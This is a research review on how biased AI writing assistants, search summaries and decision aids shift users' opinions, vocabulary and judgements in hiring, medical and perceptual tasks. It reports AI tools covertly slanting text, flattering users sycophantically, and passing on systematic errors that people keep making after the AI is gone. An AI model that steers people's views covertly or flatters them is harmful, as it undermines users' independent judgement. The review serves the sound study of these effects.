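The assistant had a stronger effect than the list of arguments had on the group that read it, so new information is probably not the whole explanation. It could still explain some of the effect. A writer who had never thought about how universities compare applicants from different schools might read a good argument for standardised tests and sensibly change her mind.

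This comparison shows that the arguments' effect depended on how people met them, but the information in them may still have played a part. People read the list once, before they began writing, while suggestions kept appearing when they had stopped to think. They may have paid more attention to an argument that appeared when they needed one. An experiment could separate the effect of attention from the effect of writing by showing the same suggestions at the same moments without letting people use them.

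Williams-Ceci and colleagues think people's opinions shift partly because the assistant leads them to put one-sided views into their own essays. Older psychology research has shown that getting people to write in favour of a position can move them towards it, and Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written something that doesn't match one's opinion, which a person can relieve by adjusting the opinion. The second is self-perception, in which people without a firm view work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. A woman who reads a case for testing in her own essay may conclude that she supports it. The third is biased scanning, in which arguments for one side are easier to recall when people give their opinions in the survey.

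The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, although the difference matters for whether small biases add up. A writer may forget an argument within a week. But someone who has come to think of herself as a supporter of testing might go on to read and write accordingly, and she could keep her new view after she has forgotten the essay.

About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too, which seems at first to count against all three. They chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The participants of 2023 accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If the people who accepted none were similar, they probably began further from its position than average, and comparing them with the unaided group would understate how far they moved.

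In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that writers can take an assistant's ideas without taking its words. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant, playing back a recording of each session and pausing at each suggestion to ask what the person had been thinking. Several described being interrupted. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they themselves thought, and often accepted it if it wasn't wrong. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of points about fake news, harassment and mental health because they were real problems. Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

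Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that their essay mentioned it were about four times as high. The odds that they mentioned it in text they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Some of this link arose because the assistant continued whatever the writer had already begun. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because people were assigned to them at random. Compared with people who had no assistant, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections.

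The interviews also suggest why so few people felt influenced. Participants felt in control because they could delete or change anything, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered and never saw the ones it left out.

### From the laboratory to everyday writing

In all these opinion experiments, the researchers made the assistant as one-sided as they could. In the 2023 experiment, raters judged that 86% of its complete sentences supported the intended view. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what such a tool could do. The half-point shift is therefore an estimate of what an owner could achieve by giving a popular assistant a hidden instruction, and the effect of an ordinary model's latent bias is probably smaller. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial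 assistants also distort what people write without any such instruction, for instance by making writers' opinions look more extreme, but this finding concerns how readers see the writer, not what the writer believes.

Researchers recruited the participants from online panels and paid them to write. Someone paid for a short essay may accept help more readily than someone writing to her local newspaper. In 2023, the assistant affected essays finished in under 160 seconds almost twice as much as essays that took four to six minutes, though its effect on the slower writers was still clear. Few people write essays on fracking in ordinary life, and a suggestion in an email about a meeting is unlikely to change anyone's politics. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The arithmetic may be right, but the experiments measured answers to survey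 questions, not votes.

Each participant also used the assistant only once, and the final survey came immediately afterward. Nobody yet knows how long the shift lasts or whether writing more essays would add to it. The closest evidence comes from conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

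If a writing assistant's effect faded as fast as in the first of these studies, it would shrink by about 60% in a month, or about 19% a week. In the simple model of repeated nudges, one slanted essay a week would then build up to roughly five times the effect of a single essay. For the shift found in 2026, that would be about 2.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Few people could move that far, so later essays would almost certainly add less than the first.

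The effect doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate here either. If it shrank by 60% every month, about 1% would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten, yet the second study still found about 15%. Only an experiment that follows the same writers for months could show whether a person's tenth slanted essay adds to the small part that remains.

### Writing that grows more alike

If millions of people take suggestions from the same few models, the effect might show up in their language before it does in opinion polls. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) looked for such an effect in an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks'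 leave. Only some of them had suggestions from GPT-4o.

The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to favour any culture, so its lean was already in the model. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed enough of a clue.

The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then calculated how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails to the boss, which hardly mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

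Some convergence was inevitable because the model supplied about half the text of the Indian essays and two-fifths of the American ones. To check its direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with AI in each country with essays written without it in the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The content also changed. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

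These results are less certain than they look. The statistical test of similarity counts nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent evidence, although the texts come from only 118 people. The numbers for what people chose are also too small to show a change in taste. Sushi was the favourite food in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it, while Christmas was about equally common in both groups.

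### Chatbot words in everyday speech

Text written with an assistant contains the assistant's words, so it can't show whether the writer has picked up a habit. Unscripted speech is a better test. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended the work to episodes published up to April 2026. They used software to pick out spontaneous conversation, which left 824,634 episodes and 737,083 hours of talk.

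The researchers first identified words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, by asking OpenAI's models to polish texts that people had written before its release. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have used each of these words if ChatGPT had never appeared. They based each estimate on a combination of other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and whose use had followed the same path before November 2022. The table shows how the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from that estimate.

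| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% higher | 15% lower |
| Education | 32% higher | 11% lower |
| Business | 31% higher | 30% lower |
| Sample from all categories | 9% higher | 35% lower |

Sports podcasts showed no rise. This pattern is consistent with an influence that began among people who use chatbots or read a lot of AI-assisted text. It also isn't limited to one word. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined.

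Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot alone could cause such a change. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the delay was only three minutes, the podcasts are the only evidence here that such habits can last.

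The podcasts show that a preference built into one company's models can spread through a large population within about 18 months and reach speech that no assistant helped to produce. This is evidence about wording, though, and opinions may not spread as easily. Someone who says "delve" instead of "explore" has not taken a side on anything, and nobody asked the podcasters for their views on taxes or immigration. People also have little reason to resist a new synonym, while they may have strong reasons to resist an argument against their own party.

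Such an influence can also reverse, as it did with "delve". Use of the word peaked around mid-2024, when the press and social media had begun to treat it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers started to avoid it because they didn't want to sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than before. To correct a habit in this way, people have to recognise where it came from, which is easier with a single noticeable word than with a tendency to mention one side's arguments first.

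## AI summaries of search results and history

Reading an AI summary takes less effort than writing with an assistant. A person types a question, reads a paragraph and often moves on without accepting a suggestion or putting her name to the text. She is exposed to any slant in the summary for only a few moments, but she may read several summaries a day.

### A summary added to the same results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the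 middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to make the summaries one-sided.

Everything in the summaries came from headlines and short descriptions that all participants could read on the same page. This is an advantage over the experiments with writing assistants, in which people may have changed their minds because the assistant told them something new. But participants may still have taken in different information. They spent about as long on the page with or without a summary, so those who read one probably read fewer of the results and may have missed arguments for the other side.

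Participants then rated the food or practice on six-point scales, said how likely they were to consume it and gave their view of a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved the average answer towards the summary's position, compared with the average answer of people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
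|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intention to consume it | 0.09 SD (could be chance) | 0.21 SD |
| View of the policy | 0.04 SD (could be chance) | 0.23 SD |

The shift in attitudes was about 0.4 points on the six-point scale, slightly more than in the 2023 study of the opinionated writing assistant. The effects on intentions and policy views were weaker, especially for the summaries of benefits. The differences between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, so they don't establish that warnings persuade people better than praise does.

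Placement mattered less than the experiments on search rankings might suggest, perhaps because a labelled AI summary stands out wherever it appears. A summary of harms moved attitudes 0.17 SD further at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was 0.10 SD, which could be due to chance. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

Summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the subject and people who trusted AI. With summaries of harms, familiarity made no clear difference, and trust made a difference only to intentions and policy views. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, so part of the link with trust may be due to people trusting AI more because they found the summary convincing.

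### Biased answers in a flattering tone

An AI search tool can favour one side of an issue, and it can also flatter its users. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment that tested the two separately. Participants received search answers about ranked-choice voting, a lesser-known system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The answers either supported or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The biased information strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

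The result for familiarity fits what Xu and colleagues found with summaries of benefits, but the result for trust is the opposite. In this experiment, biased content had less influence on people who already trusted AI and more influence on people who held "machine heuristic" beliefs, roughly the assumption that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. The two studies may have measured different things. Someone might trust AI because they use it every day and know where it goes wrong, without assuming that it is unbiased.

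In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann ran a study with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, and found that AI advice moved choices away from people's initial leanings on average. This happened even though the model was clearly sycophantic, flattering people and offering more points in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Nearly all the expert predictions that the researchers collected beforehand were wrong. A reply that mostly agrees with someone can still mention a consideration they had missed, and if the tool is also slanted, those considerations may tend to come from one side.

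### Two accurate accounts of one strike

The summaries in these experiments were one-sided by design. A model can also produce a slanted summary without any such instruction, and every statement in it can be true. Suppose that a town's bus drivers once went on strike for nine days. One summary might read:

> After passengers attacked two drivers, the town's bus drivers stopped work for nine days to demand safer vehicles. The council refused to meet them for a week, then agreed to fit protective screens.

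Another might read:

> The town's bus drivers stopped work for nine days, and hundreds of patients missed hospital appointments. Strikers smashed a window at the depot. After the settlement, the council raised fares by 4%.

Both summaries could be accurate accounts of the same strike. The first explains why the drivers stopped work but doesn't mention how the strike hurt anyone else, while the second describes that harm and omits the attacks. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a list of techniques like these to detect covert political bias. The list covers what a text includes, omits or prioritizes, and has an entry for "nut-picking", which means highlighting the most extreme or embarrassing examples from one side. The second summary arguably does this with the window.

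Shu and colleagues tested whether such differences affect opinions, using summaries of two historical events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In 1968, student groups in the Third World Liberation Front campaigned for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, and their protests led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Each of the 1,912 American participants read summaries of both events, written either by Wikipedia or by GPT-4o, which produced three versions. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

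| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal instruction | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative instruction | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The second row makes this a more direct test of latent bias than the other opinion experiments described so far, in which researchers chose which side the tool would take. Here the researchers asked for a factual account and used what the model wrote, and readers' opinions differed from those of people who had read an encyclopedia. The request gave GPT-4o the role of "historian and teacher", but its accounts leaned the same way under a simpler instruction without the role. Its accounts of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing.

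The default version had about half the effect of the version with a liberal instruction when both were compared with Wikipedia. The liberal instruction moved the average by 0.10 points relative to the default, and the conservative one moved it by 0.21. If a company's users already read the default summaries, a hidden conservative instruction would therefore move the average more than a liberal one.

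The questions were about general issues, not about what happened in 1919 or 1968. This matters for accumulation because few people read about the same event repeatedly, but someone might read about a strike one month, a protest the next and a riot after that. If each summary moves their general view of protest slightly in the same direction, the effects could add up across topics. The experiment didn't test whether they do.

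### How firm the result is

An effect of 0.14 SD is small, and the estimate is imprecise. If the four groups were about equal in size, the true effect could plausibly be between 0.01 and 0.27 SD.

Shu and colleagues also looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group. That alone isn't surprising, because an effect of this size would usually go undetected in a group a third as large. But they also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. If the summaries had no effect in any group, they shouldn't have changed the overall average either. One possible explanation for the overall difference is that slightly more liberals happened to read the default summaries than the Wikipedia ones, which would have raised the simple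 average without anyone changing their mind. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that latent bias changes opinions, and a larger repeat could easily find a smaller effect or none.

The evidence for instructed bias is stronger. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own political lean and made the text less persuasive.

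The study also used Wikipedia as its baseline and had no group that answered without reading a summary. The 0.10-point gap could therefore mean that GPT-4o made readers more liberal, that Wikipedia made them more conservative, or both.

The two events were also similar, both little-known protests that the political left tends to view with sympathy. Daniel Karell, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks or the 2021 riot at the US Capitol would probably have had none, because many people already have firm views about those events. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones may describe a strike differently.

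### When Google writes a summary

In these experiments, researchers showed participants a summary. In ordinary searches, Google decides when to show a summary, called an AI Overview, above the results, and it doesn't publish its criteria.

*Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) describes a study by Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, of more than 17,000 Google results pages for political and news searches made in Australia between April and June 2025. Nearly half of the searches produced an AI Overview, although Google had suggested that it would limit them on hard news. Searches about political issues tended to get the fullest explanations, often without prominent links next to the text. Searches for political news or about political processes often got shorter ones. For some searches,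 most often those about politicians and sensitive topics, Google displayed a message that no overview was available, without explaining why.

Caution about politicians and breaking news reduces the chance of a damaging false claim about a candidate. But a long explanation of an issue such as housing or immigration leaves more room for choices of emphasis like those that distinguish the two accounts of the bus strike.

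The wording of a search also makes a large difference to whether Google shows an AI summary. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. Summaries appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 7.5% of those about politics, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, across all subjects. A search for a senator's name will probably return a list of links, while a question about how a new law works will probably get an AI answer. People who ask such a question may know little about the subject, and in several of these experiments the people who knew least were the easiest to influence.

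Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also checked 98,020 claims against the pages that the summaries cited. They found support for 89%, while 4% conflicted with the cited pages or had contradictory support there, and 7% didn't appear in them. The cited websites scored higher for credibility than the ordinary results on the same search page. These results are fairly good for accuracy, but checking claims one at a time can't show which true claims a summary left out.

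There is much less evidence on which way real summaries lean. The best attempt to find out covered a Swiss referendum in June 2026, in which voters rejected a proposal to cap the country's population at 10 million. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes how AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich collected about 48,000 AI summaries from Google and Bing during the campaign. According to Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*, 43% of the Google searches produced an AI summary, and more of the linked sources opposed the proposal than supported it.

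The summaries themselves did not necessarily oppose the proposal. Feinheit, a Zurich advertising agency, did its own analysis and judged that Google's AI Overviews favoured the proposal's supporters, while ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave more prominence to arguments against it. If that is right, a voter who used both Google products would have seen opposite slants, which might have partly cancelled out. Hertweck told Swissinfo that the overviews usually listed arguments on both sides but sometimes explained one side at length and barely mentioned the other. This was an initial impression, and the researchers had not yet measured how balanced the text was.

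### Fewer visits to other sources

Someone who read only the first account of the bus strike would have to open another page to learn about the missed hospital appointments. AI summaries make people less likely to do that.

Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) used a field experiment with 1,065 Americans in January and February 2026 to measure the change. Participants installed a Chrome extension and used Google as usual for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A second group saw the normal page. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or got around the extension that their results are only exploratory.

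About 42% of searches triggered an overview. In those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times on average when they could see the overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. They clicked on no outside website in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. In searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

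The whole effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks, although Google may place them there for different kinds of search. The first few results lost the most visits. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, and those without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

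The links inside a summary do little to make up for the lost visits. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, though the true figure may be slightly higher because the study counted only the first three sources. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study was observational, but its result is in the same direction as the experiment's.

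So if Google's summary of a contested issue is slanted, most readers will see nothing from outside the results page to compare it with. Participants in the experiment on raw milk and fluoride couldn't open any of the links on their page. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, but 72% of real searches with an overview end without an outside click, so the page was more realistic than it may seem.

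However, the loss is smaller than it might appear. Even without a summary, more than half of these searches ended without a click, which means many people were already relying on headlines and short extracts. People who visit another site aren't necessarily checking what they read, since they also click to buy things or to read more from the same side of an argument.

Google argued in a Munich court that people can verify its answers, but the court found it liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the ADM+S Centre reports. The ruling, from June 2026, is preliminary, according to eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It*. It concerned allegedly defamatory statements, which the person they describe has good reason to look for and challenge, but nobody has a similar reason to check thousands of accurate summaries for omissions.

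Reading only AI summaries may also leave people more open to the slant of later ones. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. The results support the theory that people gain shallower knowledge from an AI summary than from an ordinary web search, even when the core facts are the same. The proposed reason is that they don't have to find and combine the sources themselves. People who know little about a subject also seem easier to influence. Testing whether a habit of reading summaries makes people easier to sway would require following the same readers over many searches.

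## Learning a bias from repeated work with an AI assistant

Writing assistants and AI summaries can influence people by giving them arguments and facts. An AI tool that screens job applications or flags suspicious payments may give only a verdict, but someone who works with it may see hundreds of verdicts in a week. If those verdicts are biased in one direction, the person could pick up the bias and apply it to cases they judge before seeing the tool's answer.

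*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments that tested this possibility with 1,401 people. The best known experiment involved sad and happy faces.

### How a small bias grew

Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of sad and happy photographs, so Glickman and Sharot knew the right answer, which was "more sad" for exactly half the groups. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came at the start, when they gave that answer for 57% of the first groups, compared with 52% of the rest.

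The researchers then trained an image-recognition algorithm on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65% of the groups as more sad. When they trained the same algorithm on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

The bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15 because people's answers were unreliable as well as biased, with only 63% correct. If answers had nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them were "more sad", the best way to predict them would be to answer "more sad" every time, which would be right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the algorithm on random answers with this bias, it classified every group as more sad. When they added the same 3-point bias to otherwise correct answers, the algorithm's bias stayed at 3 points. Training therefore amplifies a bias most when the human judgements behind it are inconsistent.

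Finally, 50 new people judged 150 groups of faces alone and then 300 with the algorithm. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the algorithm disagreed. In a separate experiment without a partner, people changed 4% of their answers.

More importantly, their first answers changed, even though they gave these before seeing the algorithm's answer for that group. Working alone, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the algorithm, this rose from 51% in the first block of 50 groups to 61% in the last, by which point they had taken on about three-quarters of the algorithm's bias. The bias kept growing with practice, although nobody gave the participants any reason to see more sadness. In the experiments with repeated biased searches, by contrast, most of the change came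 from the first exposure.

Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop in which an algorithm trained on slightly biased human answers becomes more biased than the people who gave them, and its users then learn the larger bias. They ran the loop only once and didn't train a second algorithm on the answers of the people who had become more biased, so the experiment can't show how far the bias would grow. Someone who only learns to imitate a tool will end up no more biased than the tool, so the bias would grow further only if a new tool were trained on the users' answers.

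### Working with people instead

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with answers from other people instead of the algorithm. They also ran two versions in which they misled participants about whether the answers came from people or the algorithm.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
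|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 33% | 51% | 61% |
| Algorithm | Person | 17% | 51% | 55% |
| People | Algorithm | 32% | 49% | 55% |
| People | Person | 11% | no clear change (average 51%) | |

The label on an answer had a large effect on whether people deferred to it. People changed their own answers about as often when they saw human answers labelled as AI as when they saw the algorithm's actual answers. Both the label and the answers themselves affected how much bias people learned over time.

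This doesn't rule out people learning a bias from a colleague. The human answers came from 50 different people, six from each, and leaned towards "more sad" by only about 5 points. One colleague with a strong and steady bias might have had more influence.

### Why a consistent error is easier to learn

In another experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms, for 30 rounds each. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors just as large on average but in random directions. Again, people gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

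Participants overestimated by 0.6 points on their own and by 2.7 points when they worked with the biased algorithm. With the randomly wrong algorithm they overestimated by 1.2 points, which wasn't clearly different from their result on their own. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias increased by 5 points on average, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, and it grew over the blocks.

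An AI tool that makes the same mistake every time biases a user's estimates more than a group of colleagues who disagree with one another. Suppose that an algorithm always overestimates by 20 points, and that a user closes 1% of the gap between her estimates and the algorithm's after each round. After 100 rounds, she will overestimate by about 13 points. If the algorithm is instead 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half, her adjustments mostly cancel out.

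Consistency also helps people learn from an accurate tool. The accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the biased algorithm influenced participants as much as the accurate one did, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of any race make up only 44% of financial managers.

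In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed sets of three Stable Diffusion images for 1.5 seconds each, while a control group viewed abstract patterns. Afterwards, both groups repeated the task. White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38% in the group that saw the Stable Diffusion images and fell from 28% to 27% in the control group.

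Looking at generated pictures is closer to ordinary life than judging dots, since people often glance at them in advertisements and presentations. But participants knew the images were meant to show financial managers and answered a question about financial managers right afterwards, so some may have used the pictures as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants would treat a real applicant differently.

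### Advice that confirms or contradicts a stereotype

The people who judged faces with the algorithm had almost no bias when they began. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) studied people who were already biased. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose words from a short list to describe each person's character. They judged 24 faces alone and then 24 more with what they believed was an AI's advice. Earlier research had measured how strongly people associate each word with men or women.

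Without advice, participants tended to choose stereotypically male words for men and stereotypically female words for women. Advice that followed the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, while advice that contradicted them reversed the tendency, so participants chose more stereotypically male words for women than for men. The table shows participants' final bias as a share of the bias in the advice.

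| Form of the advice | Advice that confirmed stereotypes | Advice that contradicted them |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words, first experiment | 37% | 21% |
| Highlighted words, second experiment | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 descriptions that kept close to the listed words | 51% | 45% (difference could be chance) |
| GPT-3.5 descriptions in freer wording | 51% | 40% (difference could be chance) |

The gap between the columns may overstate how much people resisted contradictory advice, because the measure doesn't subtract the bias they started with. That bias raises the figures for confirming advice and lowers those for contradictory advice.

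People accepted suggestions about women equally often whether or not these fitted the stereotype, but were less willing to accept stereotypically female words for men. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning for equality have challenged stereotypes about women more than those about men. No group as a whole moved against biased advice. But if scores in the second experiment followed a bell curve, about one in six people still favoured the stereotypes despite advice that contradicted them.

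Neutral advice had mixed results. Descriptions using words with no strong link to either gender removed the participants' bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 had more freedom over the wording, and participants chose the neutral words less often.

The advice was always on the screen when participants made the choices that showed these effects, so the experiments show that people follow a biased tool, but not that they learn its bias.

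### Choosing whom to interview

Hiring involves similar judgements about strangers, with more at stake. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for jobs that ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Everyone did the task first without AI, then three times with simulated recommendations. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. These are the results for high-status jobs:

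| AI recommendations | Chance of picking more White than non-White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its recommendations so closely that the difference could be due to chance. Even people who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices strongly when the AI recommended only non-White candidates for these jobs.

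The 90% figure makes the behaviour sound more extreme than it was, because participants had to choose three of the four qualified people. Those who favoured White candidates picked two White men and one other, so the White share of all interviews rose from about 50% to 63%. The candidates were also about equally good, so people could use the AI's recommendation to break a tie without feeling that they had chosen someone worse. A recruiter who sees a clear difference in quality may be harder to sway. Still, an increase of this size across thousands of jobs would matter a great deal to applicants.

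### Deciding alone afterwards

Because the round without AI always came first, Wilson and colleagues couldn't test whether people would keep favouring the same candidates after the recommendations stopped. Better evidence comes from a simulated medical task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped working with it. In three later experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings could prevent this. The last experiment also included a group that never received AI advice.

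In that experiment, 243 people decided whether pictures of tissue showed a fictitious disease, using a simple rule based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Two groups judged 60 pictures with advice from an AI, which was always wrong when 60% of the cells were dark and otherwise right. One group had first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The researchers then told both groups that the AI was off and had them judge 25 more pictures without advice. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture the AI always got wrong.

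| Group | First 60 pictures | Last 25 pictures, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI advice, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

People who were not warned had an error rate 31 points higher than the unassisted group while the AI was on and 18 points higher after it was turned off, so more than half of the effect remained. People who had worked with the AI also tended to extend its error to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. The number of errors varied widely between people, so the average probably reflects a minority who often repeated the AI's mistake and many who rarely did.

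The warning may have helped, since the warned group did not make clearly more errors after the AI was turned off than people who had never used it. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups could be due to chance. In the first of the three experiments, telling people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced their errors while they were using it, compared with telling them nothing. Telling them that 80% were correct, which means the same thing, had no clear effect.

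The evidence from hiring studies is more mixed. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 570 people did a simulated hiring task. Those who had evaluated candidates with very attractive AI-generated faces then rated candidates with photographs of real people lower for hireability and trustworthiness, and put fewer of them forward for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The real candidates probably looked worse by comparison with the generated faces, so a tool can affect later judgements even when it gives no advice or decisions to copy.

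Among professional recruiters, seeing an AI's recommendations first was associated with fairer choices. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters could look at a list of candidates recommended by AI before searching the database themselves. The AI's lists were less balanced between men and women than those the recruiters made without it, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates on their own.

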